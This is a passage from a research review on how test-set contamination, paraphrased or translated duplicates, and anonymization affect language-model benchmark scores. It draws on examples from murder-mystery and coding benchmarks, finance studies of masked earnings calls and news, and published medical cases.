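| MuSR, new stories from the same facts | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP, rewritten versions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 |

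On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the model trained on exact duplicates or retold stories. The model can't have recognized the stories in the half it didn't train on, so it must have learned how to solve such mysteries, apparently from the worked solutions. In a shorter training run, solutions by Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR itself, brought accuracy to about 86% or 87%, while solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini brought it to only about 82%. Which model wrote the solutions mattered more than whether the stories were exact or retold.

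Training on exact duplicates of half the MBPP problems raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and by only 2.4 on the other, which suggests that the model memorized particular solutions. Training on rewritten versions raised accuracy on the two halves by similar amounts, 8.7 and 7.2 points. It also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The rewritten material therefore seems to have improved the model's programming more than its memory of the test. But the samples were small, so memorization could have added several points even though the gains on the two halves differed by only 1.5.

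The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark. Paraphrasing alone had little effect, but combining it with shuffled clues and changed categories reduced accuracy to about 28% on both halves.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on new items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Their evidence that it does not improve on related benchmarks is weak. The related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored only 28%, barely better than guessing. When a model does that poorly, a modest improvement in skill may not show up in its score.

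Masking or rewording the test would not remove this kind of gain, because the model does not need to recognize the item. For the same reason, comparing original and paraphrased scores, as *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* does, would barely reveal the gain.

Whether the gain is misleading depends on what the test is for, as it does with having read the Bergen report. A model that got better at diagnosing new lead poisoning cases would be useful to a hospital, but its higher score would overstate its diagnostic reasoning in general.

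### Training with a more realistic share of duplicates

Fine-tuning only on test items is very different from ordinary training, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed copies of MuSR stories into general training examples. They based the number of copies on their MBPP search, in which about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were semantic duplicates. This gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples.

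The training set had 10,000 examples. In the contaminated versions, 500 of these came from 125 MuSR stories, each included as either four exact copies or four different retellings. The next table shows the gain over a model trained only on clean examples, after ten passes over the data.

| Gain over the clean model (points) | Exact, stories used | Exact, other stories | Retold, stories used | Retold, other stories |
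|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 23.0 | 0.2 | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.8 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37.7 | 11.7 | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Subtracting the gain on other stories from the gain on the stories used in training gives a rough measure of memory for particular items. The difference is 23 to 32 points for exact copies and 3 to 6 for retellings. After training on exact copies, the two Qwen models answered at least 99% of the stories correctly. With only 125 stories in each half, some or all of the difference for retellings could be chance.

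The share of murder mysteries in this training data was still unrealistic. Four copies of each story in 10,000 examples may be a plausible rate, but copying 125 stories made mysteries 5% of the data. The researchers had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's original training data. For Olmo 3, part of the gain on other stories also came from a decline in the clean model, whose accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

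These results are consistent with the large gains that Yang and colleagues found. A MuSR story contains all the facts needed to solve it, so a model can improve by learning a method. Many MMLU questions depend on a fact that the question does not state, which a model can learn from a reworded copy but not from practicing on other questions. The Bergen question is like these MMLU questions, because a model must already know that pellets in a joint can release lead years later.

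### How paraphrases affect verbatim recall

Retellings contribute much less to a model's memory of an exact text. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a near copy strengthens a model's memory of the original. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted about half of them, chosen at random, into a collection of books. Each inserted passage appeared once in its original form and nine times in a modified form. They then trained existing models further on the books.

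After training, a detector scored each original passage by how well the model predicted it. The researchers calculated the detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen passage from the training data above one that was not there. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then repeated the experiment with different numbers of exact copies and looked for the number, *v*, that gave the same AUC. The exact duplicate equivalent of one modified copy is

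ρ = (*v* − 1) ÷ (10 − 1).

The formula subtracts 1 from both numbers because every set includes one exact copy. A ρ of 1 means a modified copy strengthens the memory as much as an exact one, and a ρ of 0 means it adds nothing. In one run, the researchers replaced 10 of the 100 tokens in each modified copy. The AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36 ÷ 9, or about 0.60.

| Modified copy | Exact duplicate equivalent (ρ) |
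|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

These values are for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. A passage with 15 random tokens no longer makes complete sense, but it strengthened the model's memory of the original more than any paraphrase did. Replacing 10 tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones raised ρ only from 0.54 to 0.65.

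When a language model trains on "a right hand he cannot lift at the wrist", it becomes more likely to continue "a right hand he cannot" with "lift". The paraphrase "right-sided wrist drop" doesn't train it on that sequence of words, but a copy with a few random errors still trains it on the sequences between the errors.

GPT-4o's paraphrases kept about 29% of the original's four-token sequences, Mistral's 16% and Llama's 8%, and their values of ρ fell in the same order. Shilov and colleagues conclude that verbatim memory depends mostly on shared sequences and only slightly on shared meaning. Their token-replacement experiments support this, because gibberish passages gave similar results to readable ones.

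The experiment does not show whether paraphrases alone could make a model memorize the original, because every inserted passage also appeared once word for word. The models were also small, with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and the researchers added the passages in a short period of further training. They note that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

### Why answers can improve without verbatim recall

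Shilov and colleagues tested memory of a text's exact wording, while Yang and colleagues counted correct answers. A paraphrase can therefore have a low exact duplicate equivalent and still raise a test score. A model can learn that lead pellets can poison someone without being able to reproduce the sentence that says so. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that their models answered questions about invented events before they could complete all the documents describing them.

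Training on varied material can even make a fact easier to use. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on repeated statements of a fact with training on restatements, questions and implications. Models trained on the varied material were better at applying the fact, combining it with others and reasoning about what would follow if it were different. That material included more than paraphrases, so the result does not show what rewording alone contributes. Still, lecturers' summaries and discussions of a case probably provide similar variety.

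The benefit of paraphrases also depends on model size and training settings. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion parameters but slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. When the larger models saw a single version repeatedly, their performance improved for about 20 exposures, leveled off, and then fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving until about 40 exposures. Paraphrases still helped the models learn facts when batches (the text processed between updates) were small, but much of the advantage disappeared with larger batches. Shilov and colleagues' models were all smaller than those that benefited.

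Larger models may also treat a paraphrase more like another copy of the same text. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculated how training on each of 1,000 web texts, and on translations of them, would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, the changes from a text and its translation were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English texts, but they became consistently more similar in stronger models.

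If this continues at larger scales, a frontier model could learn nearly the same thing from the Bergen report as from a Norwegian summary of it. But Kazdan and colleagues measured only the direction of the changes. They did not train large models on translated test items and check their answers, so the calculation cannot show how much a test score would rise.

### Translated test items

Translating a test removes nearly all the word sequences it shares with the original, so if training on the translation raises a model's score on the original, the gain can't come mainly from verbatim recall. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of a test's items in Arabic, then tested the models in English.

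| English MMLU accuracy (%) | No Arabic test items | All test items in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 58.1 |

Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of Arabic questions in the training data, while two detectors designed for English text mostly failed to detect the exposure. Translation therefore does not stop contamination from affecting a test, but some of the gain may not come from recalling answers. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it may have improved by learning to answer in the right format.

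The results were less consistent on XQuAD, where the model receives a passage and must find the answer in it. Three models scored higher after training on all the Arabic items, but Mistral's score fell from 30.2 to 11.4. A remembered answer is less useful when the passage already contains it. Heavy training on Arabic may also have disrupted Mistral's answers in English.

Adding Arabic questions also increased the total training, and Abbas and colleagues held back no test items. The MMLU gains therefore combine recall of particular answers with the effects of extra training. To separate the two, the researchers could have translated only half of the questions, kept the amount of training constant and compared the models' English scores on the two halves.

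## Tests that ask a model to name the source of an anonymized text

Researchers outside the companies that build commercial models don't know exactly what those models trained on, so they cannot repeat the planting experiments on them. But they can remove a text's surface identifiers and ask a model where the text comes from. Finance researchers have done much of this work, because a model's knowledge of companies can ruin their experiments.

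Suppose a researcher tests whether a model can predict share prices by showing it the transcript of Apple's January 2019 earnings call and asking whether the shares will rise over the coming year. They rose strongly, and a model trained on data up to 2023 may know this even if it never saw the transcript, so she can't judge its forecasting skill from a correct answer. Economists call this look-ahead bias, and Angulo and colleagues classify it as temporal contamination.

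Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably stop it from using them. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o in its general instructions that its knowledge ended in 2010, then asked it for US growth rates. For quarters after 2010, 98% of its answers were on the correct side of 2.5%, compared with 40% for the few quarters after its real cutoff in October 2023. When the researchers repeated the restriction in the question itself, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, but a refusal does not show that it had no access to the figures. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) reports that Sarkar and Vafa, in earlier work on earnings calls, also found that instructions reduce the bias from knowing later events without eliminating it. Many researchers therefore hide the company's identity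 instead.

### Naming the company behind an earnings call

Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the chief executive's opening statement from earnings calls between January 2006 and September 2023, all before GPT-4o's cutoff. They had a language model replace names, places, products, industries, dates and every number with placeholders such as "name_x" and "number_a", and instructed it to make sure that not even an expert analyst could recognize the company or its industry. They then asked GPT-4o for the company's stock ticker, the quarter and the year, and told it to guess if unsure.

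One statement came from Ethan Allen, a US furniture maker. After masking, it still mentioned wholesale backlogs, a retail division, design centers, a large order held back at the customer's request, and a benefit from tax law changes. GPT-4o correctly named the company and the period, the first quarter of 2018. As with the findings in the Bergen case, the combination of details points to one source. The tax detail may have helped with the date, because the United States cut corporate taxes at the end of 2017.

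The researchers looked separately at seven large technology companies.

| Company | Calls | Company correct (%) | Year correct (%) | Quarter and year correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 74 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| Meta | 49 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia | 62 | 93.5 | 50.0 | 1.6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 74 | 91.9 | 59.5 | 6.8 |
| Tesla | 56 | 85.7 | 39.3 | 3.6 |
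| Amazon | 75 | 85.3 | 30.7 | 4.0 |

The figures for quarters probably understate what GPT-4o recognized. It got the year right for 73.5% of Meta's calls, so picking quarters at random would have got both quarter and year right for about 18%, but it managed only 2%. A mismatch in labels would explain this. Companies discuss a quarter's results after it ends. If the model named the quarter when the call took place while the researchers' data gave the quarter under discussion, or the reverse, nearly every quarter would count as wrong, along with the year for about one call in four. Meta's results fit this closely. The mismatch would not affect Apple's results because its financial year starts about three months before the calendar year, so its first-quarter call takes place in the first calendar quarter.

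GPT-4o did worse on smaller companies. It correctly identified 65.8% of companies in the top third by market value, 40.8% in the middle third and 30.9% in the bottom third. Even 30.9% is far above what guessing among thousands of listed companies would produce.

### What a correct guess shows

A model can name the source of a transcript it never trained on, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with the anonymous peer reviews. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) tested the smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on calls from November 2023 onward, after its knowledge cutoff. Name-finding software masked names, places, dates and numbers, but the model still identified 66.9% of the companies. It could not have memorized these calls, so it must have relied on what it knew about the companies.

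Lopez-Lira and colleagues' tests on news headlines support the same conclusion. In one, they showed GPT-4o at least ten masked headlines together, all about one company and from a single month. In another, they also removed the original wording by having GPT-4o turn each headline into a sentence about its likely economic effect, which GPT-4o mini then masked. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a statement that the firm could gain revenue by reaching new consumers in an unnamed location.

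| Masked text | Company named, before cutoff (%) | Company named, after cutoff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A month of headlines, all companies | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| Economic effect, Apple | 46.3 | 39.2 |
| Economic effect, Microsoft | 21.6 | 27.0 |
| Economic effect, Tesla | 27.5 | 27.4 |
| Economic effect, Amazon | 19.2 | 22.7 |

The samples from after the cutoff are small, but they show no sign of the collapse in accuracy that would occur if GPT-4o could name companies only from texts it had memorized. Some of the correct answers may not involve recognition. A model that answers "Apple" by default will be right about many vague sentences on Apple. Lopez-Lira and colleagues could check for this by counting how often GPT-4o named Apple when the sentence was about another company.

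The same habit may explain GPT-4o's results on identifying industries. Choosing among five industry groups, it correctly placed 62.4% of the sentences about consumer companies, which Lopez-Lira and colleagues contrast with the 20% expected from guessing. But it did worse than guessing on technology, manufacturing and health companies, and its accuracy over all five groups was only about 25%, so it probably chose "consumer" too often.

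Single headlines gave GPT-4o much less information. For the largest companies, it named the right one for 7.5% of headlines from before the cutoff, compared with 1.4% for random guessing and 7.0% for always naming the company with the most headlines. After the cutoff, its accuracy was 6.9%, slightly below random guessing. Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat the lost advantage as a sign that GPT-4o had relied on memory. But its accuracy had hardly changed, and the random-guessing baseline rose because the later sample contained 14 companies instead of 71.

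A correct guess is a problem for a forecasting study however the model reached it, because a model that identifies the company as Apple can use what it has learned about Apple's later success. For a benchmark, a correct guess is only weak evidence that the model recalled the answer.

### What a failed guess leaves open

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a model can also use its memory without being able to name the company. They compare the real model with an imaginary one, trained in the same way but only on data up to the date of the text. They call a task future-invariant if both models would give the same answer. Listing the people named in a 2007 article is future-invariant, but judging whether an article about the housing market sounds optimistic may not be, because the real model's training data covers the 2008 crash.

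By their definition, masking is valid if the masked task is future-invariant and the model still outperforms a simple baseline on it. The second condition rules out cases where masking may have removed evidence the model needed.

Researchers cannot compare the real model's answers with the imaginary model's, because the imaginary model does not exist. If the real model names the company, it has access to knowledge that the masking should have blocked. If it cannot name the company, it may still use knowledge of the industry, the economy or the period. For example, in a masked earnings call from February 2020, an airline's managers might mention a new virus. A model that cannot identify the airline may still know that air travel was about to collapse.

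Models can often recognize the period a text comes from. GPT-4o was given about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, with the names left in but no date. It identified the year 98.5% of the time and the exact day 47.0% of the time, compared with 28.8% and 7.9% for newspapers published after its cutoff. Masking made dates much harder to recover. Given a month of masked headlines about one company, GPT-4o named the year 19.7% of the time, but 50.5% of the time for headlines from the last 21 months before the cutoff.

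Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to keeping only the texts whose company a model cannot name. In addition to a failed identification test, they want a reason to believe that the model cannot access its stored knowledge in any other way. This is a demanding standard, and their argument does not establish whether the remaining bias is large enough to explain a forecasting result or too small to matter.

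### Masking and paraphrasing until the model fails

*Entity Neutering* (Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and colleagues, 2025) reports much more success. A language model masks terms that point to the company and paraphrases the text, and then an independent model tries to name the company. These steps repeat until the independent model fails.

Engelberg and colleagues applied this method to more than 500,000 financial news articles. Afterward, ChatGPT and other models named the right company no more often than chance. The researchers also had a model judge each article's sentiment, meaning whether the news was good or bad for the company. For articles the models could not identify, the judgments of the original and neutered versions agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted share returns about equally well. The researchers also demonstrated the method on earnings calls and on the part of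 annual reports where managers discuss results.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe their masking as entity neutering, but the prompts they publish ask only for masking, without paraphrasing or repeated tests. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. *Anonymization and Information Loss* used the fuller procedure on earnings calls, in up to three rounds, masking more aggressively each time. It paraphrased a text only if masking alone had failed to hide the company or the date. After this procedure, GPT-4o mini could name 9.0% of the companies, compared with 66.9% after masking with the name-finding software. The two methods also masked different things, so the drop does not show how much paraphrasing helped.

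Longer texts are also easier to identify, because each extra detail narrows the list of possible companies. An earnings call in that study averages 9,539 tokens, far more than a typical news article, which may be why the full procedure left 9% of the companies recognizable in calls but reduced identification to chance in news articles. In Lopez-Lira and colleagues' headline tests, GPT-4o correctly identified the largest companies about 7.5% of the time from one headline and 55.6% of the time from a month of headlines.

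A company's fame explains large differences within Lopez-Lira and colleagues' results, but less of the difference between the two studies. Famous companies receive the most news coverage, so if models could still recognize them easily, they would score well above chance at identifying companies across all 500,000 articles.

The rule for ending the cycle can also make anonymization look better than it is. Suppose the testing model recognizes a company half the time, depending on small changes in the text, and that paraphrasing does not actually make the company harder to recognize. With two tests in each of three rounds, the chance that the model fails at least once is

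1 − (1/2)⁶ = 98.4%.

Nearly every text would pass, but a model would still identify half of them in a new test. Engelberg and colleagues partly guard against this by checking the finished texts with several models, though a stronger model released later might recognize texts that all of them missed. The sentiment result also covers only the articles that the models failed to identify, which may be the most routine ones, where hiding the company changes little.

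Some researchers avoid placeholders such as "name_x" and "number_a". *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* proposes replacing each name or other identifying detail with a similar one from a different text. The resulting text reads more naturally. However, if a substitute is a real company's name, what the model learned about that company in training could introduce a new bias in place of the old one.

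### The information that anonymizing destroys

In the Bergen case, the details that identify the patient are also the ones a doctor needs, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues see the same trade-off in finance. A headline about a smartphone maker with weak demand in China in late 2018 is useful to a forecaster but also points to Apple.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* measured how much useful information anonymization removes. GPT-4o mini read the original transcript and both anonymized versions of each earnings call and estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within twelve months. The researchers then compared these estimates with S&P's downgrades. All 2,488 calls in the main sample took place after the model's cutoff, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training.

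| Version of the transcript | Companies GPT-4o mini could name (%) | Rise in downgrade risk per standard deviation of the model's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name visible | 6.1 |
| Masked by name-finding software | 66.9 | 4.7 |
| Masked and paraphrased in rounds | 9.0 | 4.9 |

A larger number in the last column means the model's score predicts downgrades better. Anonymizing the text reduced that number by about a fifth, and the anonymized score added no predictive power when the researchers used it together with the original score. The loss came from hiding numbers, people and organizations, which also changed how the model read the rest of the text. For example, "Margins fell number_a percent" could describe a minor setback or a crisis.

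The two anonymized versions lost about the same amount of information, although the model could name seven times as many companies in one as in the other. This suggests that the trade-off is more complicated than Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe, because hiding a company more effectively does not have to remove more information. The loss depends largely on which details the researcher removes. The name-finding software removed many details that helped the model assess credit risk, but this did little to conceal the company.

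The model's scores can also stay similar while losing some of their value. The correlation between the original and anonymized scores was about 0.90, which sounds as reassuring as Engelberg and colleagues' 90% agreement on sentiment. To find the texts that anonymizing had changed most, the researchers defined

Gap = |A ÷ ρ − R|,

where R is the original score, A is the anonymized score and ρ is the correlation between them, with both scores in standard deviations from the average. If a call's score falls from 1.0 to 0.45 and ρ is 0.9, the gap is |0.5 − 1.0| = 0.5. Under their assumptions, the predictive value of the anonymized score is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + Gap²), so it is 20% lower for this call than for one with no gap. In the data, anonymized scores did predict downgrades less well where the gap was larger. A researcher can calculate the gap without waiting to see which companies S&P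 downgrades.

This matters for a common way of estimating look-ahead bias, which is to compare forecasts from original texts with forecasts from anonymized ones. Engelberg and colleagues regard the difference as an upper bound on the bias. But it combines several effects:

original − anonymized = bias removed + information lost − distraction removed.

The last term comes from one of the earliest studies of the problem, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), in which Glasserman and Lin replaced company names in headlines and traded on GPT's judgments of the news. They reasoned that a name could improve results by helping the model recall what happened next, or worsen them by distracting it with general impressions of the company. Within the training period, the anonymized headlines led to better trading results than the originals,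 so distraction had outweighed any help from look-ahead bias.

The difference is therefore an upper bound only if anonymizing removes all the bias and none of the distraction. Suppose knowledge of later events adds 5 points to a model's accuracy. If anonymizing removes only 2 of those points and also loses useful information worth 1 point, accuracy falls by 3 points, which understates the bias. In the credit study, the whole difference may have come from lost information. The advantage of the original transcripts was no larger for calls before the cutoff than for calls after it, even when the researchers shortened the forecast from twelve months to three. However, the pre-cutoff sample covered only the last year before the cutoff, and a model may have memorized less about such recent events than about older ones that many later texts discuss.

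### Measuring memory separately from forecasting

In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan instead leave the company's name in the text and test whether the model forecasts better when the text is more familiar to it.

They measure familiarity with a score called lookahead propensity. As the professional body CFA UK explains, the score uses the 20% of tokens in a prompt that the model considers least likely. In a 50-token prompt, these would be the 10 most surprising tokens. If the model assigns even these a fairly high probability, it may have seen the text, or something very close to it, in training. The researchers then estimate an equation of the form

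outcome = a + b × forecast + c × familiarity + d × (forecast × familiarity).

The coefficient b measures how well the forecast predicts the outcome, and d measures how much better it predicts the outcome for familiar texts. A positive d suggests that some of the model's apparent skill is memory.

*Discussion*, a set of slides on the test, gives the main results. When the model predicted share returns from news, a one-standard-deviation rise in the familiarity score made the forecast's effect about 32% larger. When it predicted companies' investment spending from earnings calls, the effect was about 12% larger, but the evidence was much weaker. After the knowledge cutoff, familiarity no longer made a statistically significant difference in either case, although the model's forecasts could still predict outcomes. The researchers also built a measure of recall alone, which predicted real outcomes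 when familiarity was high.

Comparing results before and after the cutoff helps separate memory from other reasons a text can seem familiar. For example, a model may be better both at predicting the wording of news about large companies and at analyzing those companies. That should also be true after the cutoff, so if the effect disappears there, the result points to memory. The evidence would be stronger if the effect were clearly smaller after the cutoff than before, since a statistically insignificant result may only reflect too little data.

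This test can detect bias that an identification test misses, because it does not require the model to name anything. It can also miss bias. If a particular headline about Apple was not in the model's training data, its wording may be unfamiliar to the model even if that data included what happened to Apple's shares.

### Newer models on masked market data

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many later models outperform it. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested newer commercial models on 400 sets of masked news. For each set, the model had to identify the company from four of similar size in the same sector. The researchers picked wrong answers that received a similar amount of news to the right one, because guessing from news volume alone would have scored 36% with random alternatives. With the matched alternatives, it scored 28%.

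The commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases. If they recognized some companies and guessed the rest at the 28% rate, they recognized between 47% and 64% of the companies. Laya, an open-weight model, scored only 32%. The researchers say a model can recognize a company without remembering its returns, and they found several signs that recognition did not drive the commercial models' trading results.

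*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reached the opposite result with ten frontier models. Each model received the masked information that an AI trading agent would see for 200 combinations of stock and date, and gave its five best guesses at each ticker. The best model's guesses included the right ticker 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the ticker and the date, to within seven trading days, in more than 1.5% of cases. The paper describes both figures as close to random guessing and concludes that masking prevented the models from using their memory of the stocks.

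The tests differ in difficulty, since choosing among four companies is much easier than naming one from an entire market. Distinctive news, such as a drug approval or a retailer's store count, also survives masking well and can point to one company. The newer results therefore don't show that models have become worse at recognizing masked texts. The low identification rate in *From Knowing to Doing* also doesn't establish that the agents traded without help from memory, for the reasons Lopez-Lira and colleagues give.

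### Court decisions, novels and software

The results of similar tests in other fields also depend on how much has been written about the source. In *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus asked language models to name people in anonymized rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and in Wikipedia articles with the names masked. The models often identified the people from Wikipedia, but even the best ones struggled with the court rulings. Identification was more successful with larger models and longer texts. Published patient cases fall somewhere between people with Wikipedia articles, who usually appear in many other texts, and parties to ordinary lawsuits, who may not appear in any other text that connects their names to the facts of the case.

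In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Cramer and colleagues masked one character's name in short passages from novels and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. The passages contained no other names, so a reader who did not remember them would have almost no way to work out the answer. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book. This test measures memory more directly than naming a company does, because general knowledge of a book usually isn't enough to tell which character a passage describes. But the rest of each passage kept its original wording, so the results do not show whether GPT-4 would have recognized a paraphrase.

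A test on software can ask the model to identify part of the answer. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which a model must fix real faults in published programs, normally given a description of the problem and the program's code. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the description and asked which file contained the fault. Models named the correct file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used selection of these problems, and up to 53% of the time on problems from programs outside the benchmark. Models may do better on SWE-bench because they memorized its problems and fixes. The programs in SWE-bench are also well known, which may explain the difference, since a model that knows how a popular program organizes its files can often infer where a fault lies without having seen the fix.

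The tests on court decisions and novels used models from 2023 or earlier, and the software test used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may recognize more texts, especially if model size helps as much as it did with the Wikipedia articles.

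## Published patient cases used as test items

Studies of how well language models diagnose patients rely heavily on cases already published in journals and textbooks. A published case includes a detailed history, a confirmed diagnosis and often the specialists' reasoning. Hospital records are harder to use. Reese, Danis and colleagues (2024) note in *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* that privacy requirements keep records inside the hospital's firewall, which rules out most commercial models. Published cases also involve less paperwork. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* needed no ethics approval because its cases were public and did not identify the patients.

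Researchers often reuse the same cases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* prints a series of difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) gave 75 consecutive cases from the series to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used 61 newer cases from the series.

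Developers also train models on published cases. *TRAP* (2026) describes a public collection of 14,489 diagnostic cases from open-access case reports. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), researchers used a Gemini model to rewrite the collection's 13,092 training cases, then trained their own model on the rewritten cases, rewarding it for giving the original diagnoses.

Removing a patient's identity does not hide which publication a case comes from. Journals generally leave out patients' names, so the text in the training data is already anonymous. A real journal would have described Magnus K. as "a 46-year-old man", so deleting his name from a test question would only make it more like the printed report. The researchers who used the 61 recent cases also removed authors' names and identifiers, but they had to keep the findings that make each case unusual because a model needs them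 to diagnose it.

Some researchers avoid the problem by using unpublished cases. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used hospital records without identifiers or stated diagnoses, and *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* used 30 unreleased patient descriptions. Researchers who use published cases need a way to check whether a model has memorized them.

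### Asking a model to continue a case

The most direct check is to show a model the beginning of a case and see whether it continues the text word for word. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, using 106 patient descriptions from a casebook for DSM-5-TR, the standard American manual of mental disorders. They cut off each description at two points, after the third sentence and halfway through. At each point, they asked two OpenAI and two Google models for the exact next two or three sentences, or a plausible continuation if the model did not recognize the text.

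No model reproduced any sentence exactly. The researchers also measured overlap on two scales from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L, based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, averaged between 0.11 and 0.15. BLEU-4, based on shared runs of up to four words, averaged no more than 0.013. Sarma and colleagues call the results reassuring but accept that exposure in training may still have improved the models' diagnoses.

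They did not report how much overlap the same models would produce on text they had never seen, so the small scores have no baseline. The casebook also gives the diagnoses separately from the descriptions, so a model might have memorized which diagnosis goes with a description even if it can't recite the description.

*EarlyDx* (2026) asked models to continue radiology reports from MIMIC, a widely used collection of US hospital records. It compared each continuation with the real ending and, as a baseline, with a random report from the same collection, since radiologists use many stock phrases. Two commercial models matched a small fraction of the ten-token sequences in the real endings and none in the random reports. The longest match was twelve tokens, which could be a stock phrase. The paper concludes that earlier exposure remains possible, and that no test based only on a model's output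 can rule out exposure that changed its behavior without causing recitation.

In *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test, MELD, to eight sets of medical questions. MELD gives a model the first half of a question, without the answer options, and compares its continuation with the real second half. It scores their similarity by how many single-character changes would turn one text into the other.

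OpenAI's models had median similarities of 20% to 25%. Several open-weight models scored much higher, and some reproduced question texts from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with over 95% of characters correct. Shao and colleagues therefore used only OpenAI models for their main comparison of reasoning methods.

The researchers describe MELD as having "high precision but unknown recall". A close match strongly suggests that a model has memorized a question, but nobody knows what share of memorized questions the test catches. The precision is also limited, since the researchers reviewed close matches from two of the datasets by hand and attributed some to standard medical terminology.

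Shao and colleagues kept 862 hard questions for their benchmark, each answered correctly by fewer than half of their models. These questions had lower similarity scores than the full datasets, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that the hard questions test reasoning rather than memory. But if memory helps models answer, selecting questions this way would tend to remove memorized ones, so the lower scores would also be expected if memory had inflated results on the full datasets.

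A model can have a low MELD score even if it trained on many of the test questions. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 99.21% of the test questions in MedQA, a set of US licensing questions, share eight-word sequences with an open collection of training data. Some of these matches could be stock phrases, such as "which of the following is the most likely", which is eight words long. But if commercial training data contain even half of MedQA, OpenAI's models have trained on many questions that they do not reproduce.

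Naming the source does not seem to help models recite test items, either. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models the first halves of 180 medical questions. They named the dataset in one prompt and described the text only as a medical examination question in the other. Average overlap between the models' continuations and the real endings was almost identical in the two conditions. Of the 2,160 continuations in each condition, 10 were nearly word for word when the prompt named the dataset and 4 when it did not.

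*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) shows why a continuation test is not enough to rule out memorization. Models fine-tuned on medical benchmarks tended to produce fewer long exact matches, so they would appear largely free of memorized text in such a test, yet they could reproduce answer options that the researchers had removed from the questions.

### Comparing older and newer cases

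Comparing a model's diagnoses on cases from before and after its knowledge cutoff could in principle detect answer recall, because it measures diagnosis rather than recitation. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 70 older cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital series and on 22 cases from January to July 2024, after the model's pretraining ended in December 2023.

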